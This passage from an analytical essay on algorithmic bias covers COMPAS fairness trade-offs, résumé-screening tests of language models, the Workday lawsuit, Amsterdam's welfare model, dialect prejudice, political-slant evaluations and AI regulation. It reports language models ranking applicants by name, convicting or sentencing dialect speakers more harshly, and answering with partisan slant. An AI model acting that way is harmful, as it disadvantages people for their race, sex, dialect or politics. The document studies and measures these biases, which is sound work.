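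ProPublica mistakenly kept some reoffenders whose two-year follow-up was not yet complete, but dropped people in the same position who had not reoffended. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It also inflated the share of flags that were correct, but hardly changed the error rates, because these are calculated separately for people who reoffended and people who did not.

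### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' measures are tied together by a simple identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are correct. Suppose that the system misses 40% of future reoffenders in each of two groups, and that 60% of its flags in each group are correct.

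| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (60% of those who will reoffend) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags (two for every three correct ones) | 200 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

Group A has more reoffenders than group B, so the system flags more of its members and makes more wrong flags. Group A also has fewer members who won't reoffend, so the wrong flags affect a larger share of them. Its false positive rate is therefore higher, even though flags are equally reliable in both groups and the system misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

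A designer who wants equal false positive rates has to accept either more missed reoffenders in group A or flags that are more reliable for one group than the other. To lower group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping 60% of its flags correct, the system would have to flag so few people that it missed 74% of group A's reoffenders. For COMPAS, Chouldechova estimates that the same change would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%. If group A instead had both of group B's error rates, 78% of its flags would be correct, compared with 60% in group B. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be best to accept unequal reliability, which designers can produce by using different cut-offs for the groups.

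Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Instead of equal error rates, they require that people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who won't reoffend do too. These conditions conflict with calibration for a reason that takes only a few lines to state. If a group's scores are calibrated, their average equals the group's base rate p. Let x be the average score of those who will not reoffend and y the average of those who will. Then

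(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

If x is 0.3 and y is 0.6, for example, p must be 3/7, or about 43%. Two groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same base rate. The only exception is perfect prediction (x = 0 and y = 1), when the equation holds for any p. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. The proof applies to scores from any source, including a parole board's own estimates.

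But the base rates may be wrong. ProPublica could count only new arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 60% of the people in both groups reoffend, but the police catch five in six of those in group A and only half of those in group B. The recorded base rates will be 50% and 30%, as in the table, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, attribute the higher rearrest rate of Black men partly to heavier policing of their neighbourhoods and to racial profiling. It is hard to tell how much of the gap this explains, because the data don't show who reoffended without being caught.

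### Which measure matters

Hedden responds to the conflict by arguing that fairness doesn't require most of these measures. In Hedden's example, 40 people each hold a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and each person is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A program uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. In room A, 12 coins have a 75% chance of heads and eight have a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten a 40% chance. If the coins land heads at the labelled rates, each room gets ten heads.

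The program's false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and its false negative rates are 10% and 40% respectively. Yet it has not been unfair to anyone in room B, whose coins are harder to predict. The program violates ten of the eleven measures, all except calibration, so Hedden concludes that fairness does not require those ten. He accepts that violating one of them may still be evidence that something is wrong.

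Calibration alone is weak protection against unfair decisions. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose risk of default is below 20%. In one group, half the applicants have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk, but the bank scores them all at 30%. These scores are calibrated, since 30% of the group will default, yet the bank turns away even the applicants with a 10% risk. If it assesses another group's applicants individually, it harms the first group without justification, and a test of calibration would miss this. In the abstract of a talk announced in the blog post *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel likewise says that calibration provides "little guarantee that decisions are equitable", although he also thinks that requiring equal error rates can hurt the groups it is supposed to protect.

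Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the main argument for calibration, that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Hu imagines Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8 out of 10. The program is calibrated by race and by age, so 80% of white people with an 8 have the predicted outcome, as do 80% of 20-year-olds with an 8. But the figure is 67.5% for women with an 8 and 70% for white women of Emily's age with that score. Calibration by race doesn't establish which of these groups is the right one to judge Emily by, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. No imperfect system is calibrated for every group, since one could always form a group from the people it got wrong.

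COMPAS has the same problem. Its scores were roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. A judge who treated the rating as equally informative for both would be too severe on women. (Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.)

Hu's argument shows that calibration doesn't guarantee a correct reading of any one person's score, but it does less to undermine claims about groups. A score of 8 overstates women's risk by 12.5 points on average, and a harm-based definition of bias needs group-level facts like this. Hu considers a guarantee about group averages "cold comfort" to the person with the score, which seems right, but an auditor looking for group harm isn't trying to interpret one person's score. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine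 Bias*, objects to calibration on other grounds. In ordinary hiring, people don't think a lack of calibration is enough to make a decision unfairly biased, and he sees little reason to hold algorithms to a stricter rule.

Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people in one group relative to those in another, and that unequal concern leads to different thresholds. Suppose a judge detains white defendants when their risk is above 50% and Black defendants when it is above 30%. As with the bank's loan thresholds, these imply how the judge weighs errors. The judge treats a wrongful detention as equal to releasing someone who reoffends when the defendant is white, but as only 0.3/0.7, or 43%, as bad when the defendant is Black.

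According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King also treat unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. Groups A and B pass this test despite their different false positive rates, because each has one false positive for every false negative. COMPAS fails it, with about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants and three for every four among white defendants. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman treats such a difference as only suggestive, because base rates also affect the ratio.

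In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Lazar and Stone hold that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. The bank that gave everyone in one group the same score fails this test, assuming that group is disadvantaged. The coin program passes because no better prediction is possible and neither room has suffered an injustice. Applying the test to COMPAS would require knowing whether Northpointe could have predicted Black defendants' behaviour more accurately, which comparing error rates does not establish.

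Green and Hu, in *The Myth in the Methodology*, reject the assumption that statistics can define fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes them as saying that anyone who describes a conflict between statistics as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, attributes the apparent impossibility to a formal method and argues for a substantive one, which also considers the social conditions behind the numbers and how a decision affects people. For example, a court might reduce the consequences that depend on the score. This is a good reason not to treat any one measure as the definition of fairness. The measures are still useful, because without ProPublica's count few people outside the courts would have known about the gap.

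### Weighing errors by the harm they do

An error rate gives every error of the same kind equal weight, whatever the consequences for the person. A harm-based definition requires knowing those consequences first. If a high COMPAS score leads to jail, false positives do the harm, and Black defendants have the stronger complaint. If it leads to a place in a useful treatment programme, the harm falls on the reoffenders the system misses. It missed 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of Black ones, so white defendants would then have the stronger complaint.

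Chouldechova shows how to turn a gap in error rates into a gap in penalties. If every flag adds the same penalty, the average added penalty for people who do not reoffend differs between two groups by that penalty multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures and an extra 12 months for each flag, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts.

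Suppose the victims of missed reoffenders mostly belong to the offender's own group. Each group is then harmed by both wrong flags and misses. The next table gives the total harm per 1,000 people in groups A and B, with different weights for the two errors. The last column shows group A after the designer lowers its false positive rate to 17% as described above, which leaves 86 wrong flags and 371 misses.

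| Cost of a wrong flag and of a miss | Group B | Group A, original system | Group A, equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 240 | 400 | 457 |
| 10 and 1 | 1,320 | 2,200 | 1,229 |
| 1 and 10 | 1,320 | 2,200 | 3,800 |

If a wrong flag is ten times as bad as a miss, equalizing the false positive rates greatly helps group A, which ends up slightly better off than group B. If a miss is ten times as bad as a wrong flag, the same change leaves group A with almost three times as much harm as group B. The change helps group A only if a wrong flag is more than 1.5 times as bad as a miss. Chouldechova cites estimates that a miss is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a wrong flag, in which case the change would leave group A worse off. Someone who thinks it far worse to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one would reject those estimates. Stating the weights makes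 this disagreement clear, though statistics can't settle it.

The totals do not measure bias by themselves. Under the original system, group A suffers more than group B whatever the weights, partly because more of its members reoffend, which the system did not cause. Comparing the two versions for group A is more useful because it shows what the designer could have changed.

The same error can also harm one group more than another. A bail payment that inconveniences a rich defendant may cause a poor one to lose a job. Long argues against equal false positive rates in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020). As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, Long thinks fairness requires giving equal weight to the risk and harm of error for each group, and so using different thresholds when those harms differ. If a wrongful detention is as bad as a miss for one group, the threshold should be 50%. If it is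 twice as bad for another, the threshold for that group should be 67%. Different thresholds may therefore result from equal concern for people with unequal burdens, or from the unequal concern that worries Babic and Johnson King, and an auditor can't tell which without knowing how bad each error is for each group.

### Small groups, combined attributes and missing data

Rates for small groups are unreliable. ProPublica estimated that the odds of being flagged were about four times as high for Native American defendants as for white defendants, after adjusting for age, criminal record and other factors. But the standard error was so large that the data are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to 18 times the odds. An auditor who reports only statistically significant gaps will rarely find harm to a small group, even if it is severe.

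Combining attributes makes groups smaller still, but looking at one attribute at a time can hide a gap completely. Suppose a system has a false positive rate of 30% for Black men and white women, and 10% for Black women and white men, with equal numbers of people in each of the four groups. The rate is 20% for each race and for each sex. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Five ethnic groups, two sexes, three age bands and a yes-or-no record of disability produce 60 combinations, so 1,000 people would leave an average of about 17 in each.

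Someone has to choose which groups to check. The philosopher Benjamin Eva would choose those with social and historical importance, and would accept unequal treatment within a group if it evens out across the group. In his example, a program treats older drivers with good credit too harshly and older drivers with bad credit too leniently. Hu replies that this leniency will be little consolation to the drivers with good credit. A harm-based definition partly supports Hu, since the drivers who pay too much are worse off even if older drivers as a whole are not.

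Auditors often have no record of who belongs to which group. Edenberg and Wood note that privacy concerns, and policies of collecting as little personal data as possible, can limit the use of fairness measures. A bank that never asks about ethnicity can't compare its error rates by ethnicity. It could guess from names and addresses, but wrong guesses mix the groups together and usually make the gap look smaller. Suppose the real false positive rates are 40% and 20% in two groups of equal size. If a random fifth of the guesses are wrong, the measured rates will be 36% and 24%, and the gap will appear to be 12 percentage points instead of 20.

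## Bias in civilian uses

A researcher can send a hiring program two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the program consistently rates them differently, the name is the cause, and the difference is unjustified because a name is not evidence of ability. Such a laboratory test can therefore establish two of the three conditions in the harm-based definition. The third, that someone is worse off or more likely to become so, depends on what employers do with the ratings.

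### Tests with matched résumés

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan put 120 first names, typical of Black or white men or women, on more than 500 real résumés. Three language models then ranked the résumés by their similarity to job descriptions in nine occupations. Résumés with white names ranked significantly higher in 85% of the statistical tests, and those with Black names in 9%. Men's names led in 52% and women's in 11%. These percentages measure how often a group led, not by how much, and with about three million comparisons even a small lead can be statistically significant.

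For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models favoured women but gave Black men lower scores than comparable candidates. If hiring depended on a cut-off score, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

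David Rozado's *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025) had 22 models choose between a man and a woman for jobs in 70 occupations. Each pair of résumés appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. Across 30,800 choices, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. They also picked the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, a larger bias than the one toward women and just as arbitrary.

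Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), found that some models showed little bias when given only a résumé. But when the researchers added a real company's description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Instructions not to discriminate did not reliably prevent this.

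The results may conflict because Wilson and Caliskan's models only measured how similar two texts were, whereas developers had trained the chatbots to avoid prejudiced answers, and that training may have overcorrected. This would not explain why An and colleagues' models gave Black men lower scores. The tests also used different résumés, names and tasks, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most. An employer can't tell from any of these tests which group its own system favors.

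The size of the harm depends on how selective the employer is. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If an employer interviews 50% of one group and 47% of another, the ratio is 94%. If it interviews 10% and 7%, the gap is still 3 points but the ratio is 70%. In Rozado's test, the men's rate was 76% of the women's, but forcing a choice between nearly equal candidates exaggerates the effect of a name. Real applicants usually differ in ways that would outweigh that effect.

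Human recruiters discriminate too. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), and applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back. A model with a smaller gap could improve on the recruiter it replaces and still be biased, because nothing justifies the remaining gap. The same applies to a model that prefers women. The disadvantages women face elsewhere do not justify that preference, because no employer in these tests had chosen to compensate for them, and the man who loses the interview may not have benefited from them. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that members of a majority group need no extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim.

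Researchers have studied some groups far more than others. Of the 189 papers on AI bias that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 80% dealt with gender and 30% with race or ethnicity, but only 21% with age. Yet age is the main issue in the most important American lawsuit about hiring software.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday says more than 11,500 organizations use its personnel software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and got none, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Some rejections came within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, which could have served as a proxy for his race. The plaintiffs allege, and Workday denies, that the company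 trains its tools on employers' existing workforces, so that the tools reproduce those employers' old preferences.

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let the case continue as one of disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to sue as a group. The order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) treats the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants as a single policy, and its effect on older applicants as the critical issue. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin ruled that California's anti-discrimination law can apply even to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters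 there. She also kept alive a claim that the software uses "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as opposed to employees, sue over disparate impact.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes of applicants, and Workday answered on November 10. Its filings, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), dispute each part of a harm-based complaint:

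- The plaintiffs have not shown a difference between age groups. Their expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over do not include it.
- Most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim have no evidence that the AI features ever scored them. Customers switch these features on and configure them individually.
- Nobody has traced a lost job to Workday, whose customers decide whom to reject. The plaintiffs' sworn statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

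The last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because people join such a suit after employers turn them down and would mostly report rejections whatever software was running. Most applications are also rejected. In 2024 employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. A useful comparison would cover all applicants, including successful ones, and check whether rejection rates differ more between age groups at employers that use a feature than at employers that don't. That requires knowing each applicant's age or reasonably estimating it, for example from graduation dates.

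If the plaintiffs establish a disparity, the two sides will argue over whether it is justified. Workday says its tools consider only qualifications. But an employment gap can count against an applicant's qualifications and also result from a long illness. An employer might show that recent experience predicts good work in a job where skills date quickly, but it would have more trouble showing this for a warehouse job. Lin will hear both sides on class status on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

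### Amsterdam's welfare model

Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits and demanded large repayments. It had used a fraud risk model that gave higher scores to people without Dutch nationality. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, follows the city's attempt to build a fairer model. The model, called Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, limited it to 15 features, and left out nationality, sex and age, as well as obvious proxies such as postcodes. It also hired outside experts and consulted a council of welfare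 recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project.

Although the developers left out nationality, the model still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others in testing. In response, they reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. The following example uses invented figures for 1,000 past investigations to show how the standard version of this method works.

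| | Migration background | No migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 400 | 600 |
| Problem found | 200 (50%) | 180 (30%) |
| Weight of each case with a problem | 0.76 | 1.27 |
| Weight of each case without one | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| Weighted share with a problem | 38% | 38% |

Each weight is the number of such cases expected if problems were equally common in both groups, divided by the actual number. For migrants with a problem, the expected number is 38% of 400, or 152, and the actual number is 200, so the weight is 0.76. In the weighted data, being a migrant no longer predicts a problem, so features that only reveal whether someone is a migrant don't help the model predict problems.

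After this correction, the model did well enough in tests for the city to pilot it on real applications in 2023. In the pilot, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project that November.

Reweighting can only balance the records it is applied to. If new applicants differ from the people investigators checked in the past, a correction that suited the old cases may be too large or too small for the new ones. Balancing one attribute can also unbalance another, because if the total number of flags stays the same, lowering migrants' scores has to shift flags to other people. A pilot also yields few wrong flags in each group, so part of the reversal may have been due to chance.

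Being wrongly investigated is a burden on someone with no money who must hand over bank statements or receive a home visit, and both versions of Smart Check distributed that burden unequally. A city can justify investigations by its duty to spend public money properly, and might even justify some inequality if a model spared many honest applicants from investigation. Smart Check offered no such benefit, so its inequality could not be justified that way. However, scrapping it returned the decisions to caseworkers, and fairness then depends on how evenly they choose whom to investigate. An outsider can check this only by collecting the same figures for the caseworkers' decisions.

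### Prejudice against a dialect

A job applicant's way of writing can reveal their background even if the name is missing. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues studied this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They used pairs of short texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. One text ends "they be feelin too real", for instance, and its partner "they feel too real". The researchers put each text into a prompt about the person who says such things, and recorded how probable the model made various adjectives. The association of an adjective with the dialect is

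average of log(probability after the dialect text / probability after the standard text)

A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference. If "lazy" is twice as probable after the dialect text, the score for that pair is log 2, or about 0.69.

The models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, linked the dialect with words such as "lazy", "dirty" and "stupid". Hofmann and colleagues compared these associations with surveys of American students going back to 1933, and found that the models' covert stereotypes were at least as negative as any in the surveys. When the prompt explicitly mentioned Black people, the models' associations were much more favourable, and for GPT-4 largely positive. Training on human feedback had reduced the models' overt prejudice but not their covert prejudice.

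When asked to make decisions, the models also matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard speakers. When sentencing for murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of standard speakers.

These models are now old, but later work suggests that the problem extends to newer models and other languages. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), by Minh Duc Bui and colleagues, tested seven regional dialects and found negative associations and biased decisions in every model. Describing someone as a dialect speaker increased the bias more than showing the dialect itself, the reverse of the pattern for African American English. This may be because developers have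 trained models to be careful about race but not about speakers of German dialects.

Since the paired texts have the same meaning, the dialect gives no good reason to convict anyone or to offer them a worse job. No court lets GPT-4 pass sentence, so the trials show what the model would do if it had that power. The risk is more immediate when employers use a language model to score applicants' written answers or interview transcripts. Removing names would not help dialect speakers. Rewriting every answer in standard English before scoring might help, but applicants would then depend on an accurate translation, and an employer hiring a writer would have a fair reason to want the original.

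### Political bias in chatbots

In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Vikings and American founders. Its developers had wanted to avoid showing only white people, but their correction made historical scenes inaccurate. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that President Trump signed in July 2025, includes such images among its examples. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology that distorts facts about race and sex. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

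OpenAI published a test of its own that October, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic phrased in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model graded the answers for five faults:

- stating political opinions as the model's own
- amplifying the user's slant
- dismissing the user's view
- covering only one side
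- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any political bias. Strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones did.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as requests for arguments for and against the same policy. A model counted as even-handed if it helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The grader was an Anthropic model, and a grader may fail to detect a bias it shares with the model it grades.

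Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the political slant of answers from 24 models for *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025). Respondents perceived nearly all of the models as left-leaning, and on many questions Democrats did too. A perceived slant may come from an inaccurate answer or from an accurate one that one party dislikes, and the ratings don't distinguish between the two.

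The parties here disagree about what the harm is, whereas in hiring everyone agrees that losing a job is a harm. The order defines the harm as citizens receiving false or ideological answers from tools their government paid for. OpenAI's list mostly concerns how a model treats the person using it, and Anthropic's test concerns whether one political camp gets better help than the other. Critics of the order fear that companies will adjust their models to suit whichever party controls federal contracts. They may also see a more serious bias in an image generator that hardly ever shows a Black doctor, which was the Gemini engineers' original worry.

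There is some evidence that a model's slant affects people. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had people discuss political questions with models deliberately given a partisan slant, and participants moved towards the model's side even when it opposed their own party. This shift is not necessarily a harm, since people also change their minds when they learn something. Deciding whether a slant is justified is harder still. Even-handedness is a good standard for whether abortion should be legal, where a one-sided answer would use the company's reach to promote a moral view, but it would mislead a user who asks whether vaccines cause autism. Many political questions, such as the effects of a minimum wage, mix facts and values.

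### What official texts count as bias

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by the American standards agency NIST, gives the broadest account and divides bias into three categories. Systemic bias comes from the practices of institutions that favour some groups, whether or not anyone in them is prejudiced. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative data or from the model. Human bias comes from systematic errors in thinking, such as trusting a score too much. NIST complained that engineers concentrate on the statistical category and neglect the other two. Amsterdam's developers, for example, made a careful statistical correction but had to rely on records that reflected whom earlier officials chose to investigate.

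NIST accepts that some bias is harmless, so it categorizes bias by source and treats harm separately. Ghosh and Wilson go further and argue that researchers should never use "bias" and "harm" interchangeably.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases "likely to affect the health and safety of persons", to damage fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act does not define bias, but a bias falls under this rule if it risks one of these harms, whatever the makers intended. Makers must pay special attention to feedback loops, take suitable steps to find, prevent and reduce such biases, and use data that is representative enough of the people and places the system is for. The 2024 text also lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, which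 removes one of the obstacles auditors face.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and welfare, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Ordinary European discrimination law covers such systems in the meantime.

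The American federal government has moved away from judging discrimination by its effects. In April 2025, President Trump's order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability wherever possible, and told agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had earlier supported Mobley against Workday, relying on AI guidance that it later deleted, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes. Private plaintiffs can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and a president can't repeal a statute. The employers' law firm Fisher Phillips expected more private and state claims to replace federal ones.

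### Colorado's change of course

Colorado passed the most ambitious American law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert, it required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination, including differences in impact as well as in treatment. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law on April 9, 2026, and the federal government joined the suit two weeks later. A court blocked enforcement on April 27. By mid-May the governor had signed a replacement, so the original never took effect.

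Colorado's replacement law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from January 1, 2027. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, describes it as mainly about notice, whereas the old law required steps against discrimination. An organization must tell people when it uses an automated system that materially influences a decision about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, education or public benefits. If the decision goes against someone, the organization has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". To counter automation bias, the reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and not simply default to the system's output.

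These rights help a person whose record contains a mistake, but they do less to address a pattern of bias. An applicant can correct a wrong date of employment but not a score or a prediction. Someone who learns that a program ranked them low still doesn't know whether it ranks their whole group low. The law also exempts fraud-prevention technologies, so it might not cover a model like Amsterdam's, even though public benefits are on its list.

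Colorado's new act on automated decision-making leaves discrimination itself to existing anti-discrimination statutes. Developers and users can both be liable under those statutes in proportion to their fault, and a contract can't shift the cost of one side's own conduct onto the other, according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The new act gives individuals no right to sue under it. The attorney general has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing on behalf of American business in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, criticizes this policy as too vague to rely on.

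California's rules start on the same day but cover fewer systems. They apply to a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). An employer can avoid them by having a recruiter who understands the output, considers other information and has the authority to disagree. Colorado's test of material influence fits the evidence better, because Kyra Wilson's 2025 experiment found that people with the final say often follow a biased recommendation.

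The official texts differ mainly in whether harm belongs to the definition and whether unintended effects count.

| Text | What it addresses | Does it require harm or a risk of harm? | Does it cover unintended effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST report, 2022 | Systemic, statistical and human bias | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Biases in data likely to hurt people or their rights | Yes | Yes |
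| US order on disparate impact, 2025 | Liability for unequal results | Not defined | No, it opposes such liability |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Different treatment or impact | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Notice, correction and human review | No definition of bias | Only through older laws |

### Liability for effects without intent

The argument for such liability is that learned bias rarely involves intent. Nobody at the company that built the health-care program wanted to deny nurses to sick Black patients. If the law punished only deliberate discrimination, the hospital would have had no legal reason to check the program for bias, and a company that did want to exclude a group could use a model that excluded it and claim the result was unintended.

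Secrecy strengthens the argument for defining bias by its harm, because outsiders can sometimes measure a pattern of results but can hardly ever observe a motive. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2018 complaint that Facebook let employers show job advertisements only to men. Women who might have complained were hard to find. Their lawyer explained, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." Katyal doubts that the state will solve the problem and puts more hope in companies' codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. But a company that can't be held liable for effects has little reason to write an honest impact statement.

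The federal government argues that Colorado's liability for effects causes the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. According to the Justice Department, a duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg summarizes the complaint as saying that liability based on "statistics alone" forces companies to design their products with demographics in mind. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) also reports the charge that this distorts what the models produce. The worry is reasonable, because a company facing an expensive lawsuit over a gap between racial groups may quietly add points for one group, and an applicant from another group would then lose a job because of race.

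But liability for effects does not normally rest on statistics alone. In American employment law, the plaintiffs must identify the practice that causes the gap, and the employer can then defend it by showing that the job requires it. The Supreme Court stressed in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that a statistical disparity is not enough unless the defendant's policy caused it. These rules are close to the harm-based definition, which also includes a condition about justification.

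A company can also often narrow a gap without treating anyone differently by race. The researchers who retrained the health-care program narrowed its gap by changing only the label. They needed data on race to find the fault, but using such data to test a system is different from using them to make a decision about a patient. The federal argument is stronger where no better label or feature exists. A company then has to choose between an accurate model with a gap and a less accurate one without it, and a law that gives accuracy little weight will push the company towards the less accurate model.

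Another objection is that companies should not have to pay for inequalities they did not create. A lender did not cause the poverty that makes some applicants riskier, and if it has to ignore the risk, it will pass the cost on to other customers or lend less. This is a good argument for accepting sound justifications, and for milder remedies, such as an order to change the model, when a company could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. It is a weaker argument for exempting a company that never checked whether its model caused harm.

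Who is liable also matters. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" at issue, while an employer may say that it could not see inside the software. If courts accepted both defenses, an applicant could prove an unjustified loss and still have nobody to claim against. Colorado prevents this by dividing the fault between vendor and employer. That also puts part of the cost on the vendor, which can test one model on millions of applications, while a single employer may have only a few hundred.

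## Bias in military uses

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so its rules on biased data do not protect civilians in war. Armed forces must follow international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) points out that no rule of IHL mentions bias. But IHL requires armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, and a system that is worse at recognizing some civilians as civilians puts them in more danger.

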